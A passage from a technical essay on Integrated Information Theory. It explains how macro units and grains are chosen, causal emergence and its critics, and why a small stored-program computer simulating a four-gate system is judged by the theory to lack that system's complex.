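3. **Set the background aside.** We treat the background as we would for micro units, except that for causes we look back to just before the present window instead of a single update.
4. **Translate into macro states.** We add up the chances of all the sequences that the mapping counts as "on", and do the same for "off". Multiplying the results for the separate macro units then gives the table for the whole system.

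The order of these steps matters. If we set the background aside before working out the sequences, we would freeze it in its present state, and it could not carry signals over several updates. If we translated into macro states first, we would treat the background at a coarse grain. Background units may be macro units in another complex, but they are not units of this one, so only their micro states count here.

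Two macro units may tend to switch on together because one background unit influences both. Calculating each macro unit's probability of switching on separately before the final multiplication removes this correlation, which would otherwise look like an interaction between them.

Suppose A and B form a macro unit that is on only if both are on. The pair has no background and we can use an update grain of one, so the first three steps change nothing. "Off" covers three micro states, which reduces the table from four rows to two. In those three states, the chances that both units will be on next are 0.0025, 0.0030 and 0.0030. The procedure weights them equally, so the macro unit's chance of going from off to on is the average of these values, about 0.0028. Its chance of staying on is 0.9025.

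The change also affects the weights. "Both on" is one of four starting states in the micro table and gets a quarter of the weight, while "on" is one of two in the macro table and gets half. Marshall and colleagues accept this because the calculation of φs no longer uses the constituents once the macro table exists. They take the table to describe the power the macro units have at their own grain.

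### How many possibilities there are

Even the pair allows 14 mappings. Two units have four joint states, and a mapping labels each state "on" or "off", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings. Two of them are excluded because they give every state the same label, which would leave the macro unit unable to change. The other 14 include "both are on", "at least one is on", "exactly one is on" and "A is on, whatever B's state".

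For n constituents and an update grain of τ, counted in updates of those constituents, the number of mappings is 2^(2^(τn)) − 2.

| Constituents (n) | Updates (τ) | Possible sequences | Possible mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | 256 | About 10⁷⁷ |

Swapping "on" and "off" turns half of these mappings into the other half, but halving the last number makes little practical difference. The choice of groups adds more possibilities. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues counted 4,140 ways to sort eight micro units into groups, before any choice of mapping or update grain.

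Building a macro unit in layers reduces the number of possible mappings. If four units form two meso pairs, each pair has 14 possible mappings at one update, and so does the macro unit built from the two pairs. That allows at most 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations, compared with 65,534 for building the macro unit directly from the four units.

The search has to start with small groups and work up, because whether a group qualifies as a unit depends on which smaller units could be built inside it. For four micro units A, B, C and D, we first calculate φs for every subset. Suppose AB and CD both qualify as meso units. We then compare the system of four micro units with the system of two meso units, and with mixtures such as AB with C and D. The system with the highest φs provides the constituents of a macro unit covering all four. The search must end because constituents can't overlap and the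 number of micro units is finite.

Neither way of building units is always better. Fine constituents allow more mappings, which makes it more likely that one will suit the complex. But a large set of fine units often has noise or weak connections somewhere, which makes it harder for the set to have more integrated information than all its subsets. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that layers of meso units may be crucial for a large system to form a single complex. They point out that such hierarchies are common in biology, although their examples have at most eight micro units.

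### Do these rules follow from the axioms?

IIT's developers present the rules for macro units as applications of the postulates. A rule that follows from the nature of experience would be as well justified as the theory's axioms. But a rule added to avoid awkward results would be a modelling choice, and a different choice could give a different conscious system.

None of the five axioms specifies how many states a unit has. We cannot infer that physical units have two states instead of three from the fact that an experience is specific, unitary and definite. The theory's history also counts against the two-state restriction being derived directly from the axioms. The 2018 rule allowed two or more states, and in 2023 Albantakis and colleagues set out the present axioms in full but left the number of states open. The restriction came later, with no change to the axioms.

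The best argument for the two-state rule therefore depends on a further premise, that a complex's units have no internal structure from the complex's own perspective. If we accept this, it makes sense to object to extra states that depend on internal machinery, but a macro unit with two states depends on internal machinery too. Something at the micro level has to keep the pair A and B on together, and no macro cut tests that either. The two-state rule limits how much hidden power a unit can contribute, but doesn't remove it. Two is the least arbitrary limit, since a unit with one state could not change at all, but it is still a limit that the theory's developers chose.

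The rule that macro units cannot share constituents is more closely connected to exclusion. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues derived it from the requirement that a physical element have a definite border. They added that if macro units could overlap, one could claim that any open physical system carries out any computation.

Any theory that counts interactions needs a rule against counting one unit as two because someone described it twice. Suppose someone defines two macro units, both made of A and B and both on when A and B are on. Whenever one is on, the other will probably be on next, so they appear to affect each other even though they are the same unit.

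But definiteness alone doesn't rule out overlapping units. "A with B, and B with C" is a definite list of two units, although B appears in both. To exclude it, IIT needs a separate principle that the same cause-effect power can't be counted twice. IIT doesn't apply this principle everywhere, because within a complex, B can belong to many overlapping mechanisms, and all of them can add to Φ.

Supporters can reply that units are what exists, while mechanisms are the ways those units act, alone and in combination. One person can likewise sit on several committees without becoming several people. This reasonable distinction makes the ban much easier to defend than the limit of two states. But the distinction comes from IIT's account of physical existence, and someone could accept all five axioms about experience without accepting that account.

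## Why a coarser grain can win

The rules for macro units would be pointless if the finest grain always had the highest φs, and there is good reason to expect that it would. You can work out the macro table for the pair A and B from the micro table, but not the reverse. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*, meaning that the micro facts settle the macro facts. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, describes the argument usually drawn from it, which he credits to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, that if the micro mechanisms already cause everything that happens, there is nothing left for a macro level to cause.

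The argument assumes that a more detailed description has more causal power. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) questions this with the example of a thermostat. In theory, someone could predict its reading from the state of every particle in the room, but prediction is not the same as causation, and a list of particles is a poor account of what makes the reading change.

φs does not reward detail as such. It is high when a system's state singles out one cause and one effect, and when every way of cutting the system would lose a lot. Fine detail can work against both. It can spread the probability over many states, and it can expose weak connections that a cut could sever at little cost.

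### Less noise and less convergence

Grouping can reduce noise, as a majority vote does. Suppose three neurons each copy a signal correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently. All three are right only 73% of the time, but at least two are right 97% of the time. A macro unit that is on when most of its neurons are on therefore follows the signal more reliably than any single neuron does. This reliability is called *determinism*, the degree to which a present state leads to one particular next state.

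Different states can also lead to the same next state, even in a system with no noise. This is called *degeneracy*. The pair A and B has a lot of it, because three of its four states (both off, only A on, only B on) nearly always lead to both units being off. If both units are off now, we can't tell which of the three states came before. Merging the three into one macro state removes that ambiguity.

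Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, put the two properties into a single measure called *effective information* (EI). It is the number of bits that the present state gives about the next one when an experimenter sets every present state equally often. For a system with n states:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Both terms run from 0 to 1, and both use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Determinism is 1 − H/log₂ n, where H is the average entropy of the next state given the present one. Degeneracy has the same formula, but H is the entropy of the next state when the present one is unknown. Two gates that copy each other perfectly have an EI of 2 bits, because each of their four states has one cause and one effect. The EI is zero if the gates behave at random or if all four states lead to the same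 one.

Applying the formula to A and B, and to a macro unit that is on only when both are on, gives these values.

| | Two micro units | One macro unit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 4 | 2 |
| Highest possible EI, in bits | 2 | 1 |
| Determinism | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Degeneracy | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| EI, in bits | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The macro unit has half as many states, which halves the EI it could have. Its EI is still slightly higher than the micro level's because it has almost no degeneracy and a little less noise. Hoel and his co-authors call such a gain *causal emergence*, and they found in 2013 that EI can peak at a coarse grain of units, of updates or of both. They claim only that the macro states have a tighter causal relation to one another than the micro states do. The micro level still produces everything that happens at the macro level.

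### Tighter integration

EI cannot determine the grain of a conscious system, because two unconnected groups of gates can have a high EI when counted as one system. Hoel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in 2016 with integrated information. They used Φ, which IIT used at the time to compare candidate systems; it now uses φs. In small networks with noise or degeneracy, Φ could also peak at a macro grain that grouped units, updates or both.

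Both papers used *coarse-graining*, in which a macro state depends only on how many constituents are on. This works well for groups of similar parts but poorly for a neuron, because its molecules have very different jobs and averaging over them would blur what each one does. In 2018 Marshall and colleagues turned to *black-boxing*, in which the macro state is the state of an output part and the other parts stay hidden. In a neuron, the output part might be the place where the cell starts its electrical pulse.

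A coarser grain can have higher Φ even in a system without noise. In one example, three XOR gates, which turn on when exactly one of their two inputs is on, each receive signals from the other two. Every signal passes through a COPY gate that delays it by one update, so there are nine gates in all. Φ was 0.25 for the nine gates but 1.875 when they were grouped into three black boxes, each containing an XOR gate and its two COPY gates and updating half as often.

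The COPY gates, which act as delays, explain the difference. A single COPY gate has no effect, because the XOR gate it feeds could still be on or off depending on the other input. Two COPY gates together fix the state of that XOR gate, but each has a separate cause, so the pair has no irreducible cause. Hiding the COPY gates leaves three XOR units, and each pair of units jointly constrains the past of the whole system and the next state of the third unit. A cut through the three black boxes therefore damages all the mechanisms, whereas a cut through the nine gates damages only one.

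The example also answers the argument from supervenience. Marshall and colleagues say the argument rests on confusing being a necessary part of a system with having causal power in it. The black boxes could not work without the COPY gates, but a COPY gate on its own has no effect that makes a difference to the system.

Making the grain coarser does not always help, however. The same researchers built a network of 55 NOR gates (gates that are on only when all their inputs are off), arranged so that each group of eleven acts as one majority gate.

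| Description | Micro updates per macro update | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 55 NOR gates | 1 | 0.453 |
| 20 AND and OR gates | 2 | 0.080 |
| 5 majority gates | 4 | 2.333 |

The middle description is a sensible one for an engineer, but it has the lowest Φ of the three. Most other groupings had a Φ of zero. The team found a similar pattern in a model of the proteins that control cell division in yeast, where they tested 124,176 black-box descriptions. In any given state of the cell cycle, only about 0.22% of these had a Φ above zero, so although a macro grain can have the highest Φ, one picked at random almost certainly won't.

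### Two units grouped into one

The results from 2013 to 2018 were based on effective information or Φ. The 2026 rules use φs and add a new test for macro units, so the earlier results did not automatically carry over. Marshall and colleagues used three small networks to check whether they did. The smallest is the pair A and B, with both units off. No smaller network could show the effect, because a single unit observed over several updates only accumulates noise.

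At the micro grain, the pair has a φs of just 0.005. When both units are off, A has a 0.95 chance of staying off. If noise replaces the signal from B, the chance drops only to 0.945, so cutting the connection makes almost no difference.

In the earlier macro table, the unit that is on only when A and B are both on has a 0.0028 chance of going from off to on and a 0.9025 chance of staying on. Its chance of staying off is 0.9972, and its chance of going from on to off is 0.0975, so it usually keeps its state. Cutting its connection to itself replaces its chance of being off next with the average over its two states, 0.5473. The base-2 logarithm of 0.9972/0.5473 is 0.865. On the cause side, the chance that the unit was off one update ago is 0.9972/(0.9972 + 0.0975), or 0.911, and 0.911 × 0.865 = 0.788. The effect side gives 0.86, so φs is 0.788, the smaller of the two.

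Marshall and colleagues tested all 14 mappings at this update grain, and this one had the highest φs. φs rises far more than EI does because the cut has changed. Cutting A from B tests one weak signal at a time, while each unit's own state keeps it off. Cutting the macro unit from itself tests the two units' joint effect, which is large because they stay on only if both are already on.

The result depends on the pair being off. If both units are on, replacing B's signal with noise reduces A's chance of staying on from 0.95 to 0.50. By the 2023 formulas, the two micro units then have a φs of 1.67. No single macro unit could match that, because it has only two states and its φs can be at most 1. So the same two units would be one intrinsic unit while they are off and two while they are on.

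### Four units grouped into two

The second network is a square of four units, all currently off, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. Each unit has a baseline 0.05 chance of being on at the next step. This chance rises by 0.01 if the unit is already on, by 0.1 if its neighbour in the same row is on, and by 0.8 if both units in the other row are on. Each row therefore acts on the other mainly as a pair.

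Every set of micro units has a low φs. The two rows have the highest, at 0.044 each, while all four units together have only 0.020. The value for all four is low because a cut can isolate one unit at a time. With B off, replacing A's signals to C and D with noise changes nothing, because C and D respond strongly only when A and B are both on.

Each row has a higher φs than either of its units alone (0.004), so it qualifies as a macro unit. Marshall and colleagues defined a row as on when both its units are on. The table below gives the chance that the top row is on after the next update, calculated as for the pair.

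| Present state | Chance that the top row is on next |
|---|---|
| Both rows off | 0.007 |
| Only the top row on | 0.026 |
| Only the bottom row on | 0.79 |
| Both rows on | 0.92 |

The rows now behave like two gates that copy each other. When both are off, replacing the bottom row's signal with noise lowers the top row's chance of staying off from 0.99 to 0.60. The two-row system has a φs of 1.004, more than twenty times the best micro value.

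### Eight units in two black boxes

The third network has eight units, all on, in two mirror-image halves. In the left half, A and B each copy unit G in the right half. C is on if A or B is on, apart from some noise, and two units in the right half copy C. The more of A, B and C that are on, the more likely D is to be on. D also weakly influences A and B.

Marshall and colleagues treated each half as a black box, because counting how many of the four units are on would mix up units with different jobs. Each box's state depends only on its output unit, C on the left and G on the right, over two updates. Two updates are needed because a signal from G takes one to reach A and B and another to reach C. Each half has a φs of 0.030, higher than that of any set inside it. The highest φs of any set of micro units in the network is 0.135, while the two black boxes together have a φs of 1.118.

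In the square and in this network, the researchers tried only a mapping that looked promising, and they say they did not find the maximum. Even the square has 196 combinations of mappings at one update, because each row has 14 possible mappings. The two examples show that some macro grain beats every micro system, but not which grain the theory would choose.

### Do the weights produce the gain?

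The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), objected that causal emergence comes from a choice about how to average over starting states. His example has eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight are equally likely, the present state gives 0.54 bits of information about the next one. If we merge the first seven into one macro state and make the two macro states equally likely, the present macro state gives 1 bit about the next.

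The two calculations weight the states differently, though. If all eight micro states are equally likely, the system is in the merged state seven times out of eight, and with those weights the macro description also gives 0.54 bits. Aaronson concludes that once the weights match, a macro description can never predict more than the micro description it came from.

In a published answer that Aaronson quotes, Hoel argues that the experimenter's choice of weights reveals an existing causal structure, and that nature might also drive a system so that its macro states are equally likely. Aaronson replies that nature could just as well produce many other weights. According to *Flickering Emergences* (2022), researchers use equal weights to imitate an experiment and to keep a state from counting for more just because it is common. Those are good reasons for equal weights at a given grain, but they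 don't determine at which grain the weights should be equal.

*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) extended the reply by comparing a range of measures of causation under several ways of choosing the weights. Every measure showed some causal emergence, especially where the micro level was noisy and degenerate, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. But Aaronson makes a more specific demand, that the macro weights be the ones the micro weights produce.

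We can apply that demand to the examples by giving "off" a weight of three quarters and "on" a weight of one quarter, as they would have if the four micro states were equally likely.

| | Best micro value | Macro, equal weights | Macro, matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EI of the pair | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| φs of the pair | 0.005 | 0.788 | 0.36 |
| φs of the square | 0.044 | 1.004 | 0.55 |

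Aaronson is right about EI, because accounting for his objection eliminates the macro unit's lead. Doing the same for φs cuts each macro value by about half, but the macro grain still scores much higher than the micro grain. The results differ because EI measures how much information one state carries about another, which merging states can't increase. φs also depends on selectivity, which rises when several unlikely states become one likely state, and on how much the weakest cut destroys.

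Matched weights could still change which grain wins when the φs are closer, so IIT's choice of weights needs a justification. Supporters say that a complex made of macro units has only macro states from its own perspective, so those states should be weighted equally. But the comparison of φs is supposed to establish whether the macro units have such a perspective. Supporters can answer that each candidate is first evaluated using its own states, and only then are the results compared. This answer is consistent, but a critic has no independent reason to accept it.

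### When a macro unit is too reliable

The amended definition of φs is a bigger problem for these examples. Mayner and colleagues, who first circulated it in October 2025, split intrinsic information into two quantities. *Specification* is the old intrinsic information: how strongly the present state picks out one cause or effect. *Differentiation* measures how far the system leaves other states open. For an effect e and a present state s, it is:

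differentiation = −log₂ p(e | s)

If e is certain to follow, differentiation is zero. Causes have a matching quantity, and φs can't exceed either quantity or the loss from the minimum partition. For a single unit that keeps its present state with probability p, φs now peaks at 0.427, when p is 0.744. Under the 2023 formula, φs kept rising until p reached 1.

With this change, the macro unit's reliability lowers its φs. When the pair's macro unit is off, it has a 0.9972 chance of staying off, so its differentiation is only 0.004. Its φs falls from 0.788 to 0.004, just below the 0.005 of the two micro units, so the finer grain now wins in the original example.

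When Mayner and colleagues varied the 0.05 in the pair's rule, the micro pair had the higher φs at values below 0.096, and the macro unit did from 0.096 up to 0.5. At 0.2, the amended formula gives the macro unit a φs of about 0.06. A coarser grain can still win, but by much less than one would expect from the figure of 0.788, and only if the units are noisy enough.

They expect that macro systems will often have more differentiation than their parts. Noise at the micro level carries over to the macro level, background units can change during a long update, and one macro state can hide many micro states that develop differently. All of this could be true of neurons. In the pair, the macro system has less differentiation than its parts because grouping the states removed most of the noise, which was one of the reasons for grouping them.

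The researchers also varied the reliability of a six-unit network without changing its grain. Its φs was highest at intermediate reliability, where the units were neither too random nor too predictable. The limit on differentiation affected the result only when the units were fairly reliable, so it need not matter for every system.

Differentiation changes which system wins in the square. When both rows are off, each has a 0.993 chance of staying off, so the chance that both stay off is 0.986. The resulting differentiation caps the two-row system's φs at 0.020, while a single row of micro units keeps its 0.044. The macro system therefore loses by a factor of two, though it won by a factor of twenty under the 2023 formula. One of the other 195 combinations of mappings might still beat the micro units, but Mayner and colleagues did not rerun those.

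## A small computer analysed gate by gate

IIT's developers designed the networks in the last few examples to show how a rule works. A computer is a harder test, because engineers build computers to behave like other systems. If a computer, described coarsely, could count as the system it simulates, and that system was conscious, running the right program might be enough to create a second conscious system.

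Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, examined this possibility with a computer small enough to specify every gate. They compared pairs of systems made of two-state units, in which one system is a simple stored-program computer that simulates the other. The two are *functionally equivalent*, meaning they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. The researchers conclude that, under IIT, the two systems can still differ in what they experience, or in whether they experience anything.

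### Four gates and their simulator

The first target is a system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the 117-unit computer that simulates it. The units are arranged roughly like a von Neumann computer, the standard design in which a machine keeps its program in memory and reads it out as it works.

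| Part of the computer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data registers | Hold the present state of the simulation in units P′, Q′, R′ and S′ |
| Program and instruction registers | Hold the target's transition table |
| Multiplexer | Combines the present state with the table to work out the next state |
| Buffer units | Hold the next state until the registers are ready for it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | Control when the registers change |

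Suppose P and R are on, and Q and S are off. The data registers hold the same pattern. The multiplexer, a circuit that uses some signals to select among others, finds the next pattern in the stored table. The buffer units then hold this new pattern. If each register changed as soon as its new bit was ready, the multiplexer could work from a mixture of old and new states. The clock prevents this by letting the registers change only once every eight updates.

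The user can make the machine simulate a different system by changing the bits in its stored table, without rewiring it. A system of four gates has 16 possible states, and if each state has one definite successor, listing the successors takes 16 × 4 = 64 bits. That allows 2⁶⁴ different tables, or about 18 billion billion.

Anyone who looked only at the computer's four data registers, and only at every eighth update, could not tell it from PQRS, because both go through the same sequence of states indefinitely. The match is closer than that between two calculators that give the same answers by different methods, because the computer has a register for each gate in PQRS.

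### One complex against twenty-four

PQRS forms a single complex of all four gates, with a Φ that is high for such a small system. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero. It splits into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of no more than 6. According to the 2025 essay by Marshall and colleagues, the computer splits this way in every state.

If any one cut through a system changes nothing, its φs is zero. An ordinary clock must send signals to the registers, but it can keep time without receiving any from them. If it receives none, cutting the signals from the rest of the machine to the clock changes nothing, so the machine as a whole has no integrated information. A stored program that the machine reads but never rewrites would have the same effect.

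*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), an essay on free will that was later updated to include this study, names the memory registers and the clock as parts that do have a φs above zero. This makes sense because both contain loops. A register keeps its bit by feeding its present state back to itself, and a clock needs a loop to keep ticking.

IIT assigns Φ to one complex at a time, so the 24 complexes do not add up to a larger mind. Even if each had a Φ of 6, the total of 144 would not be the Φ of any system. Tononi and his co-authors describe the computer as an aggregate of "dust" that exists as a single thing only for the people who use it.

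### Searching without 10³⁵ calculations

A machine with 117 units has 2¹¹⁷ − 1 candidate systems at the finest grain, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵. Testing a billion per second would take about five billion billion years, even without trying the many possible cuts in each candidate.

Marshall and his co-authors say that the computer's bottlenecks made shortcuts possible. A bottleneck is a central part or narrow path that signals must pass through to travel between regions. Bottlenecks help because of how φs is defined.

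Any candidate whose signals flow only one way between two of its parts has a φs of zero, so we can ignore it. In an invented example, if 117 units formed 13 separate loops of nine units, with only one-way traffic between the loops, each loop would have 2⁹ − 1 = 511 candidates. That would make 6,643 in total, few enough for an ordinary computer to check. The search can shrink this much when the wiring rules out most candidates.

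A weak cut, one that loses very little per connection, can also rule out a candidate. It puts a ceiling on the candidate's φs, and if that ceiling is lower than the φs of a smaller set inside the candidate, the candidate can't be a complex. When a candidate's parts communicate through a bottleneck, the bottleneck is a good place to look for such a cut.

The bottlenecks that make this computer easy to analyse also give it a low score. Marshall and his co-authors point out that neuromorphic computers, which imitate the organisation of nervous systems, lack these bottlenecks and would require the full calculation. Exact results are therefore easiest to obtain for the kinds of machine that are most likely to count as unconscious under IIT. We shouldn't treat this computer as typical of the machines that could exist, though that doesn't make the result for it wrong.

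### Changing the program

The researchers then replaced the target with another four-unit system, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110. Under this rule, each unit's next state depends on its own current state and those of its left and right neighbours. The unit will be on next unless all three are on, all three are off, or only the left neighbour is on.

WXYZ has a very different structure of causes and effects from PQRS, but when the computer switches to simulating WXYZ, the computer's own structures remain small and simple. So the computer can have the same function as PQRS without having the same structure, and it can change its function without changing its own structure much. Marshall and his co-authors call this a double dissociation.

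IIT's supporters expected this result. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) had already suggested that a computer would probably break up into many parts whatever software it ran. Findlay and colleagues did the calculation for one machine.

When engineers replace PQRS with WXYZ, they change how the four units respond to one another, so the target gets a new transition table. Loading a new program changes the states of some of the computer's units but not its hardware. The computer's 117 gates respond to their inputs exactly as before, so its transition table stays the same.

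But IIT calculates φs for a system in its actual state, so the program could still affect it. A stored bit can determine whether a gate passes a signal on or blocks it, which could strengthen or weaken a connection between other units. The φs of the pair A and B also depended on whether its units were on.

In their essay on free will, Tononi and colleagues say that the computer's structures would be the same whichever system it simulated. The 2025 essay makes the safer claim that they remain "qualitatively similar". The two programs show that this computer's complexes depend very little on what it is simulating, but they don't rule out that some program, on this or another machine, could move a border.

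### Could a coarser grain recover the simulated system?

The computer and PQRS have little in common at the finest grain. But IIT gives that grain no special status, and at a coarser one the two look identical, with four two-state units and the same transition table for every eighth update. It is not obvious why this coarser description shouldn't pick out a conscious system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions that the philosopher David Chalmers publicly asked why von Neumann computers cannot be conscious under IIT.

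The answer has to come from the rule for macro units, because the formula for φs uses only the macro table. If the computer's four registers had a valid macro table identical to that of PQRS, they would form a candidate system with the same φs and Φ as PQRS.

In their 2025 essay, Marshall and colleagues say that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's causes and effects at macro grains, because its intrinsic units don't match the parts that matter for the simulation and its bottlenecks rule out any complex with a high Φ. For the details they refer to a 2024 draft of *Intrinsic units*, but the main text of the published 2026 version analyses three small networks and no computer.

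There are too many macro grains to test one by one. A hundred units can be sorted into groups in more than 10¹¹⁵ ways, and a single gate followed over eight updates has about 10⁷⁷ possible mappings. A claim about every grain therefore needs a general argument, and we can build much of it by applying the 2026 rule to the computer's layout.

#### Registers as macro units

In the most natural grouping, each data register is a macro unit with an update grain of eight, and the rest of the computer is background. In the simulation, P′ influences Q′ only through the multiplexer, which combines the states of all four registers with the stored table.

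The rule lets a background unit relay signals for only one macro unit. If we assign the multiplexer to P′, we must replace the signals it receives from Q′, R′ and S′ with noise. Those three registers then have no effect on any other register, so cutting their outputs changes nothing and the φs of the four-register system is zero. If we assign the multiplexer to none of them, all four lose their influence. Marshall and colleagues designed the 2026 rule to have this consequence. When several units of a complex act together, another unit of the complex, not the background, must combine their effects.

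The clock and the stored program cause less trouble. All four registers depend on them, but neither has to carry signals from one register to another. We could assign both to P′ without changing how they work. So the difficulty is with gates that combine signals from different macro units.

#### Putting the multiplexer inside a unit

We could instead make the multiplexer part of the macro unit that contains P′. That unit could then respond to the other three, because their signals would arrive at its own constituents. But Q′, R′ and S′ also need the multiplexer, and macro units can't share constituents. When we calculate the next state of Q′, the rule replaces all the multiplexer's inputs with noise because the multiplexer belongs to another unit, so its output no longer gives Q′ any information about R′ or S′. At most one of the four macro units can therefore respond to the others as its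 counterpart in PQRS does.

Memory creates a further problem. A data register has to hold its bit for eight updates while the rest of the machine works, and it does this by copying its own previous state. But when we calculate the next state of one macro unit, we replace every input to the constituents of the other units with noise, including each constituent's input from itself. A register in another unit therefore loses its bit at the first update, and any gate that reads it afterwards gets a random bit.

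This step is meant to stop one unit from passing on another's influence, but it also prevents a unit from exerting its own influence over time by staying in the same state. That seems harsh, because it would apply equally to a group of neurons that affected another group by firing steadily throughout a macro update.

#### Other groupings

If the multiplexer were a single macro unit, it would have only two states, so it could not switch P′ on and Q′ off while also controlling R′ and S′ separately. Splitting it into several macro units would avoid that limit, but the system would then have more than four units, and P′ would affect Q′ only through other units. Such a system might conceivably be integrated, but it would have a different transition table from PQRS and therefore a different structure of causes and effects.

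Any larger unit must also be maximally irreducible within. For example, the register P′ and the buffer unit that supplies its next bit can't be grouped into a unit. The buffer sends a signal to the register, but the register can affect the buffer only through the multiplexer, which is outside the group, so the group has a φs of zero.

Adding enough gates to close the loop might not help. If P′ is a single gate that is holding its bit by copying itself, its φs is 1 under the 2023 formula, and a group containing P′ would qualify only if the group's φs were higher. The whole computer cannot qualify as a single macro unit, because its φs is zero.

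### The argument in premises

We can now set out the argument that running the program does not create the complex of the simulated system.

1. To contain the complex of PQRS, the computer would need four valid macro units with the same transition table as PQRS.
2. In that table, the next state of more than one unit depends on the states of other units.
3. In the computer, the data registers influence one another only through a single multiplexer, which serves all four.
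4. The multiplexer can be a constituent of one macro unit, or relay signals for one, but it cannot do either for several.
5. At most one of the four macro units can therefore respond to the others as the table requires.
6. So no set of four valid macro units has the transition table of PQRS, and the computer does not contain its complex.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since a system in which only one unit responded to the others could not form a complex of four. The third describes how this machine works. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because without it the four-register description would be valid and would have the same φs as PQRS.

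Supporters can defend the fourth premise by appealing to IIT's ban on double counting, since the multiplexer's power would otherwise count towards both P′ and Q′.

A critic could reply that a shared part can do different jobs at different times. If a multiplexer computed the next state of P′ during one update and that of Q′ during another, crediting it to each unit only during that unit's turn wouldn't count anything twice. The 2026 rule excludes this arrangement because it requires a macro unit to keep the same constituents throughout its update. Supporters can say that a unit whose constituents changed would not have a definite border. But keeping the same constituents is a further condition on what counts as a unit, and the axioms about experience don't obviously require it.

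The argument also covers less than Marshall and his co-authors claim. It shows that the computer lacks the particular complex that PQRS has, but some other grouping of its gates might still form a large complex unrelated to the simulation. They rely on the bottlenecks to rule that out, which is plausible because a system whose parts communicate through a narrow channel usually has a weak place to cut. However, grouping can sometimes hide weak places inside a macro unit, as it did with the COPY gates in the 2018 example, so bottlenecks at the finest grain are not enough to rule out a large complex.

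An engineer could also build a simulator that the third premise didn't cover, by giving each of the four units its own selecting circuit and its own part of the table. Each circuit could then be part of a separate macro unit, and the argument would have to rely on the internal test for macro units and on the noise that makes registers forget. As the engineer removed shared parts and delays, the machine would become more like four gates wired together like PQRS, and eventually it would have the same complex. IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon, and *What we are is more than what we do* says that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

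### What the result leaves open

The first gap arises because the definition of φs changed. Findlay and colleagues last revised their study in March 2025, months before Mayner and colleagues circulated the amended formula. PQRS, its simulator and Rule 110 are all deterministic. Under the amended formula, a system whose next state is certain has no differentiation, so its φs is zero.

If the gates are perfectly reliable, PQRS is therefore no longer a complex, and neither are the 24 small parts of the computer. No group of gates could become a macro unit, because its constituents would need a φs above zero. The computer still has no large complex, which supports half of the study's conclusion. But the contrast between the computer and its target disappears, because according to IIT neither system is conscious.

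A little noise could restore the contrast. If each gate in PQRS took its expected state with a probability of 0.99, all four would do so with a probability of about 0.96. The differentiation would be −log₂ 0.96, which limits φs to about 0.06. With a probability of 0.9 per gate, the limit rises to 0.61. But noise also makes the simulation unreliable. If each of the computer's 117 gates were 99% reliable, all of them would behave as expected in a single update only 31% of the time, and each step of the simulation takes eight updates. A fair comparison would need a computer that reproduced the target's probabilities despite the noise in its own gates. In the 2025 essay, Marshall and his co-authors propose a study of this kind, with controlled randomness in both the target and a neuromorphic simulator.

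The result also concerns one kind of design. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, and possibly even the neurons of a human brain, without having a human's experience. The 2025 essay supports this by arguing that engineers could enlarge the same design indefinitely without removing the features that break it up. That is reasonable if enlarging the machine only means adding memory and a bigger table. But the argument extends the result by analogy, and each new connection or departure from the design would need checking, especially in a commercial chip. The researchers leave open whether neuromorphic and quantum computers could form large complexes.

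The calculation assumes that IIT is true. It shows what the theory implies about two systems that behave alike, but gives no independent evidence that only one of them has an experience. Computational functionalists, who think that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, can accept every number in the study. They would object to the step from φs to experience, and some would see the theory's different treatment of a system and its exact simulation as a reason to doubt IIT.

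## What is easy and what is hard about real machines

A commercial processor has far more parts than the 117-unit computer, but engineers already have most of the information about it that IIT's calculation requires. Marshall and colleagues divide finding φs into two jobs. The first is to obtain the transition probability matrix, and the second is to search for the cause and effect, the minimum partition, and the units and grain with the highest φs. Both jobs are hard for a brain, but we can derive a machine's matrix from its design, which leaves only the search.

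### What the design supplies

| Feature of a digital machine | What the calculation gets from it |
|---|---|
| Engineers document the wiring. | A list of units and connections, and therefore of borders to test |
| Each gate has two working voltages. | Two states per unit |
| A clock sets the moments of change. | An update of fixed length |
| Registers hold everything that carries over from one clock tick to the next. | A Markovian table, in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next |
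| Error margins absorb small disturbances. | Probabilities close to 0 or 1, whatever the heat or the slight differences between transistors |

We can work out a two-bit counter's transition table from its design alone. The low bit changes at every tick, and the high bit changes only if the low bit is on. These two rules determine all four rows, so nobody has to put the counter into each state and record what follows.

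We can also work out the counter's φs from the rules. The low bit affects the high bit but receives nothing from it, so cutting the path from high to low changes nothing, and the pair has a φs of zero. The same reasoning works for a 64-bit counter, in which each bit depends only on itself and the bits below it. Any set of two or more bits has a lowest member that receives nothing from the others, so its φs is also zero. This rules out about 18 billion billion candidates and leaves the 64 single bits, each with a φs of 1 under the 2023 formula.

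Documentation also means we don't have to write out the full table, which would be impossible for a real processor because n units need 2ⁿ rows. The table for a gate with two inputs has only four rows, so the tables for a billion such gates have four billion rows in total. We can work out any entry in the full table by multiplying the gates' separate probabilities.

### Levels below the gate

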